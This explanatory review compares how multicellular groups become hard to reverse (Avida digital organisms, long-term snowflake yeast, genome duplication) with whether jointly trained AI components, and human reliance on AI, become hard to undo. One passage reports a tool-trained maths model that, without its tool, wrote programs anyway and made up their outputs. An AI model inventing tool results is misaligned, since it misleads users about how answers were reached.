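| Explanation | How the barrier should change with time | Cells released from older groups should |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to group life | Gradual rise as ratcheting mutations spread | Compete worse, or arise less often |
| Specialisation | Little change until cells divide the labour, then a steep rise | Lack functions that solitary life requires |
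| Permanent commitment | None before members take on lifelong roles, then near-total | Be unable to found a lineage if they come from the non-reproducing caste or cell type |
| Neutral dependence | Gradual rise, even if group life brings no benefit | Need more genetic repairs |
| Continuing advantage of group life | No consistent rise | Do as well as cells from young groups |

Ratcheting and neutral dependence both predict that the barrier to reversal rises gradually, so the timing of the rise cannot distinguish them. Researchers could instead tell them apart by restoring a solitary ability that a lineage has lost and measuring the effect on its groups. Restoring the ability should harm the groups if it was lost because the loss helped them, but should make no difference if it was lost by chance.

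### Why slow reversal is not enough

Ratcheting might slow an older lineage's return to single cells, either because released cells compete badly or because mutation rarely releases any. The return might also be slow without ratcheting, because the lineage's groups have improved so much that leaving them brings little advantage.

A rough calculation shows how easily researchers could confuse them. Suppose a population contains 10 million cells, one division in 100 million produces a single-celled mutant, and these mutants have a 10 per cent advantage per generation. A new mutant's chance of surviving early random loss is about twice its advantage, or 20 per cent, so a successful one appears about every 50 generations.

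| Population | Wait for a successful mutant | Time for it to reach half the population | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young groups | 50 generations | 161 generations | About 210 |
| Older groups whose single-celled mutants are ten times rarer | 500 generations | 161 generations | About 660 |
| Older groups whose single-celled mutants have only a 3 per cent advantage | 167 generations | 537 generations | About 700 |

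The two older populations take almost the same time to revert, but different things slow them down. The smaller advantage in the last row could have arisen either because the single cells became worse or because the groups became better.

How fast a barrier grows should also depend on the life cycle. Conlin (2018), in *Microbial evolution in changing environments*, modelled a mutation that helps a group but slows the growth of the cells carrying it. The mutation did not spread in aggregative groups. In clonal groups that release single cells in every cycle, it spread only if the benefit to the group outweighed the slower growth of the cells. It spread fastest in groups that reproduce by splitting into smaller groups, as snowflake yeast does. Mutant cells become a smaller share of the group where they arise, but their number still grows, so some offspring groups consist largely of mutants.

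A mutation that lowers a cell's fitness by 2 per cent and raises its group's by 1 per cent would therefore fail in a life cycle that keeps returning to single cells, but could spread in one that never does. Mutations that help both cells and groups, by contrast, spread fastest in clonal groups that release single cells. Snowflake yeast is therefore among the best places to look for a growing barrier. If none appeared there after thousands of generations, ratcheting would be a doubtful explanation for the stability of other simple groups.

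### Digital organisms that divide their labour

The most direct test so far used evolving computer programs on a platform called Avida, where each digital cell has a genome made of computer instructions. *Suicidal selection* describes how a cell reproduces by running instructions that copy this genome, and how its offspring takes one of the eight neighbouring squares on a grid. Copying errors introduce mutations, and the cells compete for space.

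Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, used digital "multicells", each made up of many digital cells. In their world, 400 multicells competed for space, and how well a multicell reproduced depended on the computing functions its cells performed. Performing those functions also caused mutations, much as the by-products of metabolism can damage DNA, so each cell faced a trade-off between doing useful work and protecting its genome.

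Many multicells escaped this trade-off by evolving two kinds of cell. *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?* (Chase, 2014) describes the stages. At first every cell was a germ cell, able to found a new multicell, and none did the damaging work. Later all the germ cells did the work, and then only some of them did. Eventually body cells did the work and left no descendants outside the group, while the germ cells kept their genomes safe.

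*Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, a preprint by Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023), examines how division of labour affects reversal. Digital multicells again faced a trade-off between productive work and accurate inheritance, and often evolved a reproductive division of labour. Single cells could not avoid the trade-off. Single-celled revertants from differentiated multicells tended to have lower fitness than their multicellular ancestors. Conlin and colleagues conclude that division of labour can entrench group life.

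A simplified example shows how such a barrier could arise. Suppose that a genome stays intact through w units of work with probability e^(−0.1w), and that a solitary cell's fitness is its work multiplied by this probability. The cell then does best with 10 units of work. In a group of ten, nine cells each do w units and one reproduces, so the group's fitness per cell is 0.9w. These figures do not come from the experiments.

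| Cell or group | Work by each working cell | Chance that the inherited genome is intact | Fitness per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary cell using its best strategy | 10 | 37 per cent | 3.7 |
| Group with newly divided labour | 10 | 100 per cent | 9 |
| Group whose workers have evolved to work harder | 20 | 100 per cent | 18 |
| Single-celled revertant from the harder-working group | 20 | 14 per cent | 2.7 |

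A revertant from the newly divided group would do 10 units of work and have a fitness of 3.7, or 41 per cent of its group's. After the workers evolve to work harder, a revertant would have only 15 per cent of its group's fitness. The barrier has grown, but mostly because the group improved. The later revertant is only about a quarter less fit than a solitary cell whose ancestors never formed groups, and it could recover by evolving to do less work.

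The digital result is good evidence that specialisation can make leaving a group disadvantageous while the environment still rewards the damaging work. It is weaker evidence of a barrier that would remain if conditions changed. If the environment stopped rewarding that work, groups would lose much of their advantage, and single cells could avoid the damage by not doing the work. The agar plates had a similar effect on yeast by removing the benefit of sinking fast.

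An earlier digital experiment produced more complete dependence. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) studied groups of genetically identical digital organisms that had to solve several computing problems, with a penalty for switching between them. The organisms evolved to exchange messages and share out the problems. Members isolated from their groups could no longer copy themselves. Even if the environment began to favour solitary life, they would first need mutations that let them reproduce without their partners, as the specialisation account predicts.

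Conlin has also studied entrenchment in Avida and snowflake yeast. Conlin's talk abstract *The entrenchment of multicellularity* reports that two changes contribute over a relatively short time: a change in the fitness effects of mutations that would release cells, and a change in the supply of those mutations. These correspond to type 1 and type 2 ratcheting. The abstract describes ongoing work and gives no figures, so it does not establish how large either change is. Its report need not conflict with the rapid reversals on agar, since a barrier can begin to form long before it is strong enough to keep a lineage in groups.

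### Snowflake yeast after thousands of generations

The longest relevant experiment on living cells, the Multicellularity Long-Term Evolution Experiment, began in 2018. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023, *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*) deleted *ACE2* from single-celled yeast so that every population started with the same cause of clustering. They set up five populations each of yeast that could not use oxygen, yeast that had to use it, and yeast that could grow either way. Each day they let the yeast grow, then started the next culture from the clusters that sank fastest.

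After 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations, clusters in all five populations that could not use oxygen had become visible to the naked eye. Their average radius had risen from 16 to 434 micrometres, making them about 20,000 times larger by volume. A typical cluster had grown from about 100 cells to about 450,000. The yeast that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because oxygen reaches the inside of a large cluster slowly. In the yeast that could grow with or without using oxygen, clusters became only about six times larger.

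The large clusters hold together differently from their ancestors. Their cells average 2.7 times as long as they are wide, up from 1.2, and form branches that wrap around one another. In samples from one population, the largest tangle included 93 per cent of the connected pieces. Breaking a single attachment no longer frees a branch, and the material, once weaker than gelatin, is now about as tough as wood.

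This toughness keeps a cluster from breaking up, but it may not stop the lineage from reverting. The tangles form because daughter cells stay attached and build branches. A mutation that made daughters separate again would stop new branches and tangles from forming. A mutant born deep inside a cluster might have trouble getting out, but one born near the surface could leave.

When Bozdag and colleagues mixed the evolved clusters with their small ancestors, the evolved clusters rose from 52 to 99.9 per cent of the population in three days. The competition included daily selection for fast sinking, so it measured how well the yeast had adapted as groups. It did not measure how well the cells would do alone, which is needed to test for ratcheting.

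Longer cells are the most promising candidate for a ratcheting trait in this experiment. In *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits*, Montrose, Lac and colleagues (2024) traced part of the change in shape to lower levels of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. With less Hsp90, a protein that drives cell division becomes scarcer, so cells take longer to divide and keep lengthening in the meantime.

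Montrose and colleagues restored the level of Hsp90 in yeast from day 600. The cells became shorter, the clusters shrank to less than a third of their size, and the altered yeast lost to the unaltered yeast under selection for sinking. The low level of Hsp90 therefore helps the groups. The slower division it causes should harm solitary cells, because their success in the laboratory depends mainly on how fast they grow. Montrose and colleagues suggest that this delay may help to entrench group life, but they did not release cells from the clusters and measure the harm.

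They also don't know how permanent the change is. The protein that switches on Hsp90 production had become less active, but the researchers found no mutation in its gene or in the DNA sites where it binds. By day 600, the large-bodied populations carried an average of 32 mutations. Some of these lengthen cells without affecting Hsp90, so reversing one cause of the new shape would leave others in place.

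Ozan Bozdag, who started the experiment, writes on his website that the changes came "at the cost of single-cell fitness" and entrench the multicellular form, and that the laboratory is now exploring this. No one appears to have published measurements of how fit single cells from the evolved clusters are, so his claim remains a reasonable expectation. The experiment had by then passed 1,500 days, or about 7,500 generations, so researchers can test a much longer history than the 60 days behind the agar results.

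### A doubled genome that selection kept

Genome duplication in this experiment looked permanent until researchers reversed the selection. The yeast began as diploid, with two copies of each chromosome. Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, found that tetraploid yeast, which has four copies, had become dominant by day 50 in all ten populations they studied and was still present on day 1,000. In other laboratory experiments, tetraploid yeast usually reverts towards two copies within a few hundred generations.

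The doubled genome might have lasted because the yeast had evolved some way of stabilising it, or because selection for large clusters kept favouring it. Tetraploid cells are larger and longer, so they form larger clusters. When Tong and colleagues engineered tetraploid yeast and mixed it with diploid yeast, selection for sinking raised the tetraploid share from 53 to 82 per cent in three days.

To distinguish the two possibilities, they took one isolate from each population on day 1,000 and started four new populations from each isolate. The new populations grew for 70 days, or about 500 generations, on agar, which favours smaller groups. Most evolved smaller clusters. In 22 of the 40 populations, the yeast lost part of its extra DNA, and in nine of those it returned to nearly the original amount. These 22 populations descended from eight of the ten isolates. Several populations ended with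 about three copies of each chromosome, which suggests that cells were losing chromosomes a few at a time.

Continued selection was therefore the main reason the doubled genome persisted. A trait can last for 950 days and still be reversible, so persistence under constant conditions is poor evidence of entrenchment. The same caution applies to *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, in which the alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* evolved swimming groups in thick liquid. The groups persisted for 70 generations after their return to normal liquid, which shows that the trait was heritable. But 70 generations may be too few to reveal a reversal, because a single-celled mutant that started as one cell in a million, with a 10 per cent advantage per generation, would need about 145 generations to reach half the population.

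Tong and colleagues' result does not rule out some stabilisation, since 31 of the 40 populations had not returned to nearly two copies after 500 generations. Growing newly engineered tetraploids on agar alongside the old ones would test for it. If the new ones lost their extra chromosomes faster, the old genomes must have become more stable.

A population can also lose its extra chromosomes and still form clusters, even if those clusters are smaller. The agar results from day 1,000 cannot be compared directly with the rapid reversals after 60 days, because the long-term yeast lacks *ACE2* entirely and needs a mutation elsewhere to separate its cells.

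Genome duplication could change how easily such mutations cause reversion. Most new mutations in the evolved yeast were on only one of four chromosome copies. If a cell can escape its cluster only by losing a gene's function, mutations must now disable four copies instead of two. Reversion by that route would become much rarer, which is type 2 ratcheting. But if changing a single copy is enough, four copies offer twice as many chances. Extra copies should also slow the neutral loss of solitary functions, since a cell with one broken copy still has three that work.

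### An experiment that could decide

The long-term yeast allows a better test because researchers can compare frozen samples from different dates. They would begin by putting *ACE2* back into yeast from, say, days 0, 200, 400, 600 and 1,000. This is practical, since Montrose and colleagues have already inserted genes into yeast from days 200, 400 and 600.

Researchers could test whether restoring *ACE2* still separates the cells. Since the experiment began, the yeast has had little use for the separation enzymes that *ACE2* switches on. If mutations have damaged the genes for these enzymes, restoring *ACE2* would free cells from the early samples but not the later ones. Because *ACE2* also affects how quickly cells resume division after running out of food, researchers should release some cells another way, for example by switching on the separation enzymes directly.

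Next they would compete the released cells with clusters from the same date and with single cells derived from the original ancestor. They would run each competition with and without selection for fast sinking. Under type 1 ratcheting, released cells from later samples should do worse against the ancestor's single cells than those from earlier samples. If the released cells do equally well at every date but the clusters improve, living in a group reduces fitness less than it did, and no ratchet has formed.

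The comparison needs a control for ordinary adaptation to the laboratory. After 5,000 generations in the same medium, yeast may grow faster for reasons unrelated to clusters, and this could hide a handicap caused by group adaptation. Single-celled yeast kept in the same medium for the same number of generations would reveal that handicap. Engineered tetraploid single cells would show how much of any handicap comes from the doubled genome alone.

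Researchers could then test individual traits. If restoring Hsp90 helped released cells as well as harming clusters, they would have shown that low Hsp90 is a ratcheting trait.

Researchers would still need to measure how often reversion happens without help. From each frozen sample, they would grow many separate cultures of clusters, pass them through a filter that holds clusters back, and check which of the cells that pass through keep producing single cells. If a share P of the cultures contains no revertants, the average number of reversion mutations per culture is −ln P. Suppose each culture produces 100 million cells. If 37 per cent of the cultures from day 0 have no revertants, the average is about one mutation per culture, or one in 100 million divisions. If 90 per cent of those from day 1,000 have none, reversion has become roughly ten times rarer.

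Sequencing the revertants would show how many genes can free a cell when mutated, and whether that number shrinks with time. If the reversion rate fell but the set of genes stayed the same, the cause might be the doubled genome, for instance. A shrinking set would suggest that later mutations had closed off particular routes. The filter catches revertants that grow poorly. An ordinary competition would eliminate them, making reversion look rarer than it is.

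This yeast has so far shown no established division of labour, so such a test would mainly concern ratcheting and neutral change. A project funded by the John Templeton Foundation is testing whether entanglement sorts cells into reproductive and non-reproductive roles. If such roles appear, frozen samples from before and after would show whether the barrier rises steeply at that point, as the specialisation account predicts, or had already been rising for thousands of generations.

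## Could the parts of an integrated AI system become inseparable?

Many AI systems have several parts. A language model, a program trained to produce text, may run calculations in a separate tool, look up facts in a memory, or pass its work to a second model for checking. Developers can train these parts together, so that each adjusts to the others. If the adjustment goes far enough, a part might lose the ability to work alone, as animal cells did.

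Both types of ratcheting have a possible counterpart in an integrated AI system. Joint training might make a component work better inside the system and worse outside it, which would resemble type 1. As in type 2, a component might also take more work to separate, even if it is as capable as ever. For example, developers may have deleted the interface it used to run alone, the tests that would show whether it still works alone, or an older version that did work alone.

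There is little direct evidence on whether the parts of an integrated AI system become inseparable. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) divides existing methods into those that adapt a model and those that adapt its tools, and leaves adapting both together to future research. Most experiments on jointly trained models measure the whole system's performance, and only a few run a part by itself after training.

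### Entanglement in machine-learning systems

The concern is older than today's language models. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to explain why machine learning systems are expensive to maintain. One reason is entanglement. A model weighs all its inputs together, so changing one can change how best to use every other. They summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

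Entanglement can make an improvement harmful. Suppose a model overestimates delivery times by ten minutes, and engineers train a second model that corrects its output by subtracting ten. If someone later fixes the first model, the final estimate becomes ten minutes too short. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can lead to a deadlock, in which improving any one component makes the whole system worse. Similarly, in the hormone receptor that Bridgham and colleagues studied, reversing some of the changes without the others usually did harm.

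Other ties leave a component's abilities intact but make it harder to remove. Teams may use a model's output without telling the people who maintain it, who then can't tell what a change will break. Engineers also write "glue code" to move data into and out of a general-purpose package. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might contain 95 per cent glue code and 5 per cent machine learning. The glue code ties the system to the peculiarities of one package and makes alternatives hard to test.

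Systems built from language models share some of these problems. According to *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), current frameworks assign each task to a specific model, and changing that model while the system is running can break later steps that rely on the original model's output format. These accounts describe how separation becomes difficult, but they do not measure whether the separated part would still work.

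### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a component scores 80 out of 100 when it works alone. After joint training, the whole system scores 95 and the component alone scores 50. Separating the component now means a loss of 45 points. Of these, 15 reflect the benefit of working in the system (95 minus 80), and the other 30 are the effect of the ratchet (80 minus 50).

If the developers saved a copy before joint training, they can restore it and recover the 30 points at once. Otherwise they have to retrain the component. The table assumes that each round of retraining closes half the remaining gap to 80. It also includes an old copy that starts at 64 instead of 80 because a fifth of today's tasks involve data it cannot handle.

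| Rounds of retraining | Saved copy, tasks unchanged | Saved copy, a fifth of tasks new | No saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 64 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 72 | 65 |
| 2 | 80 | 76 | 72.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 | 76.3 |

The saved copy removes the ratchet entirely while the tasks stay the same, but once a fifth of the tasks have changed, it reduces the work by only about one round.

### Models trained with tools and memory

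Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest real case of this pattern in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. They took a small language model that could already solve hard mathematics problems in words and taught it to write and run short programs as it worked. They first trained it on a larger model's worked solutions, all of which used the programming tool, and then tested it with and without the tool on BeyondAIME, a set of competition-level problems.

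| Version of the model | Score with the tool | Score without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| Trained only on solutions that used the tool | 53.5 | 34.1 |
| Trained on a mixture of solutions with and without the tool | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| Finished model | 71.3 | 58.5 |

Training only on tool-based solutions raised the model's score with the tool by about 3 points but lowered its score without the tool by about 20. When it had no tool, the model often wrote programs anyway, made up their output and continued from there, so it had not simply forgotten its mathematics. In 44 per cent of its attempts, it reached the length limit before finishing.

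The dependence came from the training examples, and changing them easily removed most of it. Adding solutions written entirely in words recovered about 15 of the lost points and lowered the score with the tool by only half a point. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and the finished model did better than the original both with and without the tool.

Other experiments found little or no dependence on tools. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compared two models before and after training with tools. On GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic, their scores without tools changed from 91.6 to 91.4 and from 85.3 to 85.6. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, once with a tool for enlarging part of the picture and once without it. When tested without the tool, the two versions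 had almost the same accuracy, 0.636 and 0.644.

A model can even become less dependent on a tool as training continues. In *Tool-to-Self* (2026), which also concerns images, the advantage of having the tool peaked at 6.4 percentage points and then fell to 3.6, while overall performance kept rising. The model had probably learned to do part of what the tool did. When a partner's help allows a gene to decay, the organism instead becomes more dependent.

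Removing a built-in memory does much more damage. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a large model together with Engram, a table that stores information about short sequences of words. They then switched off the table's output without retraining the rest. The model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text supplied.

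Some of that loss is unsurprising, since the researchers had removed the table where the system stored many of its facts. But the rest of the model had also developed differently. Its fifth layer most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of a comparison model without Engram, which suggests that the table had taken over work the early layers would otherwise do. The comparison model scored only 3.4 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a model can manage fairly well without the table if it never had one. Similarly, a single cell from a lineage that never formed groups may do better than a revertant.

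The test probably exaggerates how much the model depends on the table. The researchers caution that switching off the table puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which can itself cause errors. They did not retrain the model without the table, so the result does not show how hard it would be to restore the missing function.

### Agents trained as a team

In this research, an agent is a language model that takes actions or performs a role in a larger task. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to find a path across a grid. In each pair, one agent wrote programs to search for a route, and the other checked the results and chose the moves. Both began as copies of the same small model.

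| Agents tested | Paths solved |
|---|---|
| One agent with no further training | 5 per cent |
| Each agent trained and tested alone | 11 and 14.5 per cent |
| The separately trained agents working together | 16 per cent |
| Agents trained together | 96 per cent |
| Agents trained together, then made to exchange roles | 6 per cent |

The collapse after the exchange resembles the case of the yeast proton pump, in which two proteins descended from one could no longer do each other's job. It shows that the agents had specialised, but not that either had lost the ability to work alone, because an agent with the wrong instructions may fail at a task it could manage with the right ones. To test for type 1 ratcheting, Zhao and colleagues would have had to run each jointly trained agent by itself, which they did not do.

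The specialisation was also unnecessary for this task, since the system again solved 96 per cent of the paths when a single model learned both roles. The benefit came from training in the team setting, and the developers could have got nearly all of it without creating two parts that could not replace each other.

*Compositional RL* (2026) comes closer to the missing test, because it scores models alone after training them to collaborate. The untrained model averaged 0.484, and one form of collaborative training raised this to 0.524, almost the same as the 0.526 from training for solo work. The paper's own method for improving collaboration gave the best solo score in 13 of 24 comparisons. Collaborative training improved solo performance here, so no ratchet formed.

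Dependence seems most likely where agents repeatedly respond to each other. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) found that training one agent alone usually worked as well as training the team. The exception was a pair in which one agent answered and the other decided when it should try again. When the two were trained together, the answering agent got better at finishing a second attempt, and its partner got better at judging when to ask for one. A model trained alone did not learn this joint strategy, so each agent's skill may be worth less without its partner.

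### Replacing or disabling a part

If the parts of a system have adapted to one another, replacing one should disrupt the rest. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a team of three agents, then replaced the smallest with a newer model about five times its size. Although the new agent was more capable, the team's score on a mathematics competition immediately fell by 18 per cent, then recovered gradually as training continued.

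The researchers prevented most of the fall by adjusting the new agent on 500 samples of the team's conversations before putting it to work. The prepared team also did better than one retrained from scratch with the same remaining budget. The old agents had adapted to their former partner, but a new agent could learn to work with them with little training.

Xie and colleagues also explain how agents can interfere with each other during training. Each agent reads what the others write, so updating one changes the input of the rest. If developers update the agents in turn but keep using conversations recorded at the start, the second agent trains on conversations that are one update out of date, the third on conversations two updates out of date, and so on. When all updates are the same size, the possible harm in their analysis grows in proportion to n(n + 1)/2 for n agents. If developers record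 new conversations after every update, it grows only in proportion to n.

The two totals are 6 and 3 for a team of three, but 36 and 8 for a team of eight. In an experiment with eight agents, the team trained on old conversations scored 58.7 per cent on a mathematics test, while the one trained on fresh conversations scored 87.9 per cent. Much of the interference therefore came from the shortcut of training on old conversations. In a separate test with three agents, using fresh ones required only about 11 per cent more generated text.

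Joint training sometimes accounts for only a small part of a team's success. When *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced two jointly trained agents with their untrained versions, performance fell by 3.6 points, but the untrained pair still outperformed the best single model in the comparison. Most of the team's advantage came from dividing the work, which any two suitable models could do.

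Agents can also fail with new partners because they have developed private conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) notes that older agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Its own tests mixed two language models that averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points in separate teams, and the mixed teams generally scored in between. But those models had not trained together, so they could not have developed private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) is more informative because its simulated drivers did train with partners. Drivers from five separate training runs worked together about as well as with their original partners.

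Networks can also compensate for a missing part without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, another layer made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in models of several families and sizes when they disabled smaller units called attention heads. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied from text to text.

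When a system compensates for the loss of a part, removal tests are harder to interpret, because the part may do important work even if the system copes without it. The system's ability to cope also doesn't show that the part could work alone. An attention head, for example, produces nothing useful on its own.

### Saved copies and planned repairs

Even if joint training made the parts strongly dependent on each other, developers could reverse that dependence in ways that natural selection cannot. They can store an exact copy of a component and restore it years later. A yeast lineage has no such record of its past, although biologists can keep frozen samples of it.

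Developers can also make changes that bring no benefit until all of them are complete. Selection would not favour the early steps of a mitochondrion's return to independence, but engineers could spend months rebuilding a hundred missing functions and switch the component over only when the last one worked. They could also write a new interface or substitute a different model instead of recovering the original design.

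Developers can also stop a component from losing its independence. As the experiment with mixed mathematics solutions showed, they can keep training and testing a function that the system doesn't currently use. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several methods that train models together so that each can work alone later. One of them, CORY, makes two copies of a model swap roles from time to time so that neither becomes tied to one role.

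Common interfaces also make parts easier to replace, and Sculley and colleagues recommended putting one around each package for this reason. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for systems built around language models. It describes shared communication standards as an early step, but says developers still need tests of whether components from different sources work together.

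Replacing one agent's model is harder when agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text, because the new model may represent the same information differently. *LatBridge* (2026) addresses this by training small interfaces between the language models while leaving the models unchanged. Developers can then replace one agent's model without retraining the others.

A saved copy is useful only if it still runs on current hardware and software, accepts current data and works with partners that may have changed since the developers stored it. Sculley and colleagues point out that frozen versions become outdated and that maintaining several at once is expensive. Old code can also be dangerous if it stays connected to a working system. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

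The main barrier to separating AI components is therefore cost. Developers who kept the old versions, tests and interfaces could probably separate a system fairly cheaply, while those who deleted them might decide that rebuilding was too expensive. A system could stay together for years for that reason, even though it could be separated. Separation could cost even more if people relied on the system.

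### Dependence without a new individual

Even a system whose parts could never work apart would not necessarily be a new individual in the biological sense. Its parts might still reproduce and undergo selection separately, as *Prochlorococcus* does despite depending on other microbes.

A cell that can't function alone usually can't reproduce alone either, but software that works poorly alone can still be copied. In the invented example, the component that scores 50 by itself is a poor stand-alone product, but developers can copy it as easily and exactly as when it scored 80. They can put the copy into another system, or keep it and discard its partners. The component therefore fails the first of West and colleagues' conditions, that members can replicate only as part of the group.

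Developers select among AI systems, keeping the versions that perform well and abandoning others, but they can also select individual components and combine parts from several systems in the next version. A closer parallel to a transition in individuality would be a process that copied whole systems with small variations, kept the most successful ones, and never moved a component from one system to another. Whether a component continued to be copied would then depend entirely on the success of its system, and changes that helped the system could accumulate even if they made the component useless elsewhere.

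## Could human dependence on AI become hard to undo?

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI devices could eventually become a single unit through an egalitarian transition, as a host cell and a bacterium once did. People's dependence on AI might then become as hard to reverse as a mitochondrion's dependence on its cell. Even without such a transition, people could find AI hard to give up because they have lost skills or built organisations around it.

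### How people and AI might reproduce as one

Natural selection can act on pairs of partners only if the pairs differ, some leave more descendants than others, and new pairs resemble the ones they came from. Rainey's main idea is that outside conditions, which he calls a scaffold, can impose all three requirements on partners that have no adaptations for staying together.

An experiment with bacteria illustrates the idea. Researchers started a community in each of 60 small wells, using equal numbers of red and green cells, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and used each to start two new ones. Both kinds of cell persisted for 35 rounds. When the researchers chose the survivors at random instead, the faster-growing green cells took over every community. Selection on whole communities therefore overcame the green cells' advantage within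 each one.

Rainey also describes models in which the two kinds of cell evolve interactions that keep their numbers balanced. New communities then keep resembling their parents even after the selection scheme ends. Removing the outside conditions would therefore dissolve the partnership early on, but might not later.

For people, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to own an AI device and copy its contents to a device for each of their children. Children would then inherit an AI shaped by their parent's use along with the parent's genes, and selection could act on the person and the AI together. Rainey expects that people would become more dependent on their devices over time, until the partnership no longer needed the law. He accepts that AI devices would need people from the start, while people would not fully need AI at first.

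Rainey distinguishes AI systems from other useful tools, such as hammers, to which the same argument might seem to apply. He says an AI system can learn from a person and change what that person does next, whereas a hammer barely responds to its user. He also points out that parents already pass on phones, apps and subscriptions to their children.

In 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the claim in an opinion article in *PNAS*. Its opening, reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), describes a different kind of partner from the family device: a global AI system that does not reproduce but becomes embedded in society, learns from people and influences them in return. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg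 see. AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, and people increasingly rely on them for memory and decisions. In one possible future, people would supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

A system that does not reproduce fits poorly with the conditions for selection on pairs, and Rainey's later work acknowledges the difficulty. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes:

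- A lasting AI system changes which people do well, but neither the system nor its partnership with people reproduces.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people.
- Children inherit AI systems from their parents, as in the example of the law.

Rainey places today's large language models on the first of these routes. He says such systems remain largely outside full individuality because no human–AI pair produces offspring pairs. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* adds that the paper sets out how biologists could recognise a transition but does not predict one.

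The way companies run AI services also works against the inherited-device route, because selection needs lasting differences between families' devices. A company that sends the same new model to every customer erases many of those differences, so a child's AI may resemble a stranger's as much as a parent's.

Human generations are also long. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, but 35 human generations of 28 years would take 980 years. Suppose 1 per cent of families had an inherited trait that helped them do better with AI and gave them 10 per cent more surviving descendants per generation than other families. The trait would take about 48 generations, or 1,350 years, to reach half the population. With a 1 per cent advantage, it would take nearly 13,000 years. Dependence that develops within a few years must therefore come mainly from learning and changes in organisations,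 not from inherited change in people.

### Whether people have become specialised parts

Since the mid-1990s, some scientists have suggested that human society is becoming a higher-level individual, as *Human societal development* recounts. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, doubts that human societies belong in the same category as cells, animal bodies and insect colonies.

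Two of his reasons concern whether selection could turn a society into an individual. People belong to many overlapping groups, such as families, workplaces and clubs, so it is often unclear where one group ends and another begins. Societies also tend to persist or grow instead of producing many offspring societies, which leaves few variants for selection to act on. Rainey largely agrees about societies and considers a human equivalent of a beehive extremely unlikely, but he makes a separate case for AI.

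McShea's other reasons concern the results of a transition, and they are more useful for judging dependence on AI. In highly integrated bodies and colonies, parts commit to one role and often change physically to suit it, so a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. People can change roles, for example from firefighter to pianist. Parts of a larger whole also tend to lose structures they no longer need, as mitochondria lost genes and some worker insects lost their ovaries. McShea calls this a complexity drain, and he finds no comparable loss in human anatomy. He considers the evidence that human brains have shrunk over the past few thousand years inconclusive. He adds that people are still physically able to survive alone in the wild, which, as far as anyone knows, none of their cells can do.

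McShea does not discuss AI, calls much of his own evidence impressionistic, and allows that a human transition may have begun but not finished. Still, his comparison sets a high standard for the claim about AI. People who use AI can change occupation, switch services or stop using it, and they can have children without it, so they do not meet West and colleagues' first condition for a completed transition, that members can reproduce only as part of the group.

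Heavy use of an AI does not show that the person and the AI have become one system either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) responds to Rainey and Hochberg by asking when a person and an AI would think as one system, which is a different question from whether they would evolve as one. Shi describes five levels of integration. At the lowest, taking the AI away would not change how the user normally thinks. At the highest, the person and the AI would jointly maintain and revise memories of events, and use them across many kinds of thinking. Shi says that nobody has established a case of this highest level. Even a navigation system that has become indispensable to a driver may still be an external aid.

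### Three kinds of dependence

Dependence on AI can mean a change in people's genes, in what they have learned or in how their organisations work. Each kind of change would reverse in a different way.

| What has changed | Example | What reversal would require | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited traits | People evolve to do well only with AI | Selection for people who do well without it | Many generations |
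| Personal skill | A programmer cannot find errors without AI | Practice and teaching | Weeks to years |
| Institutional reliance | A hospital stops training staff to work without AI | New training, staff and procedures, often in several organisations at once | Years, or longer if no one can teach the work |

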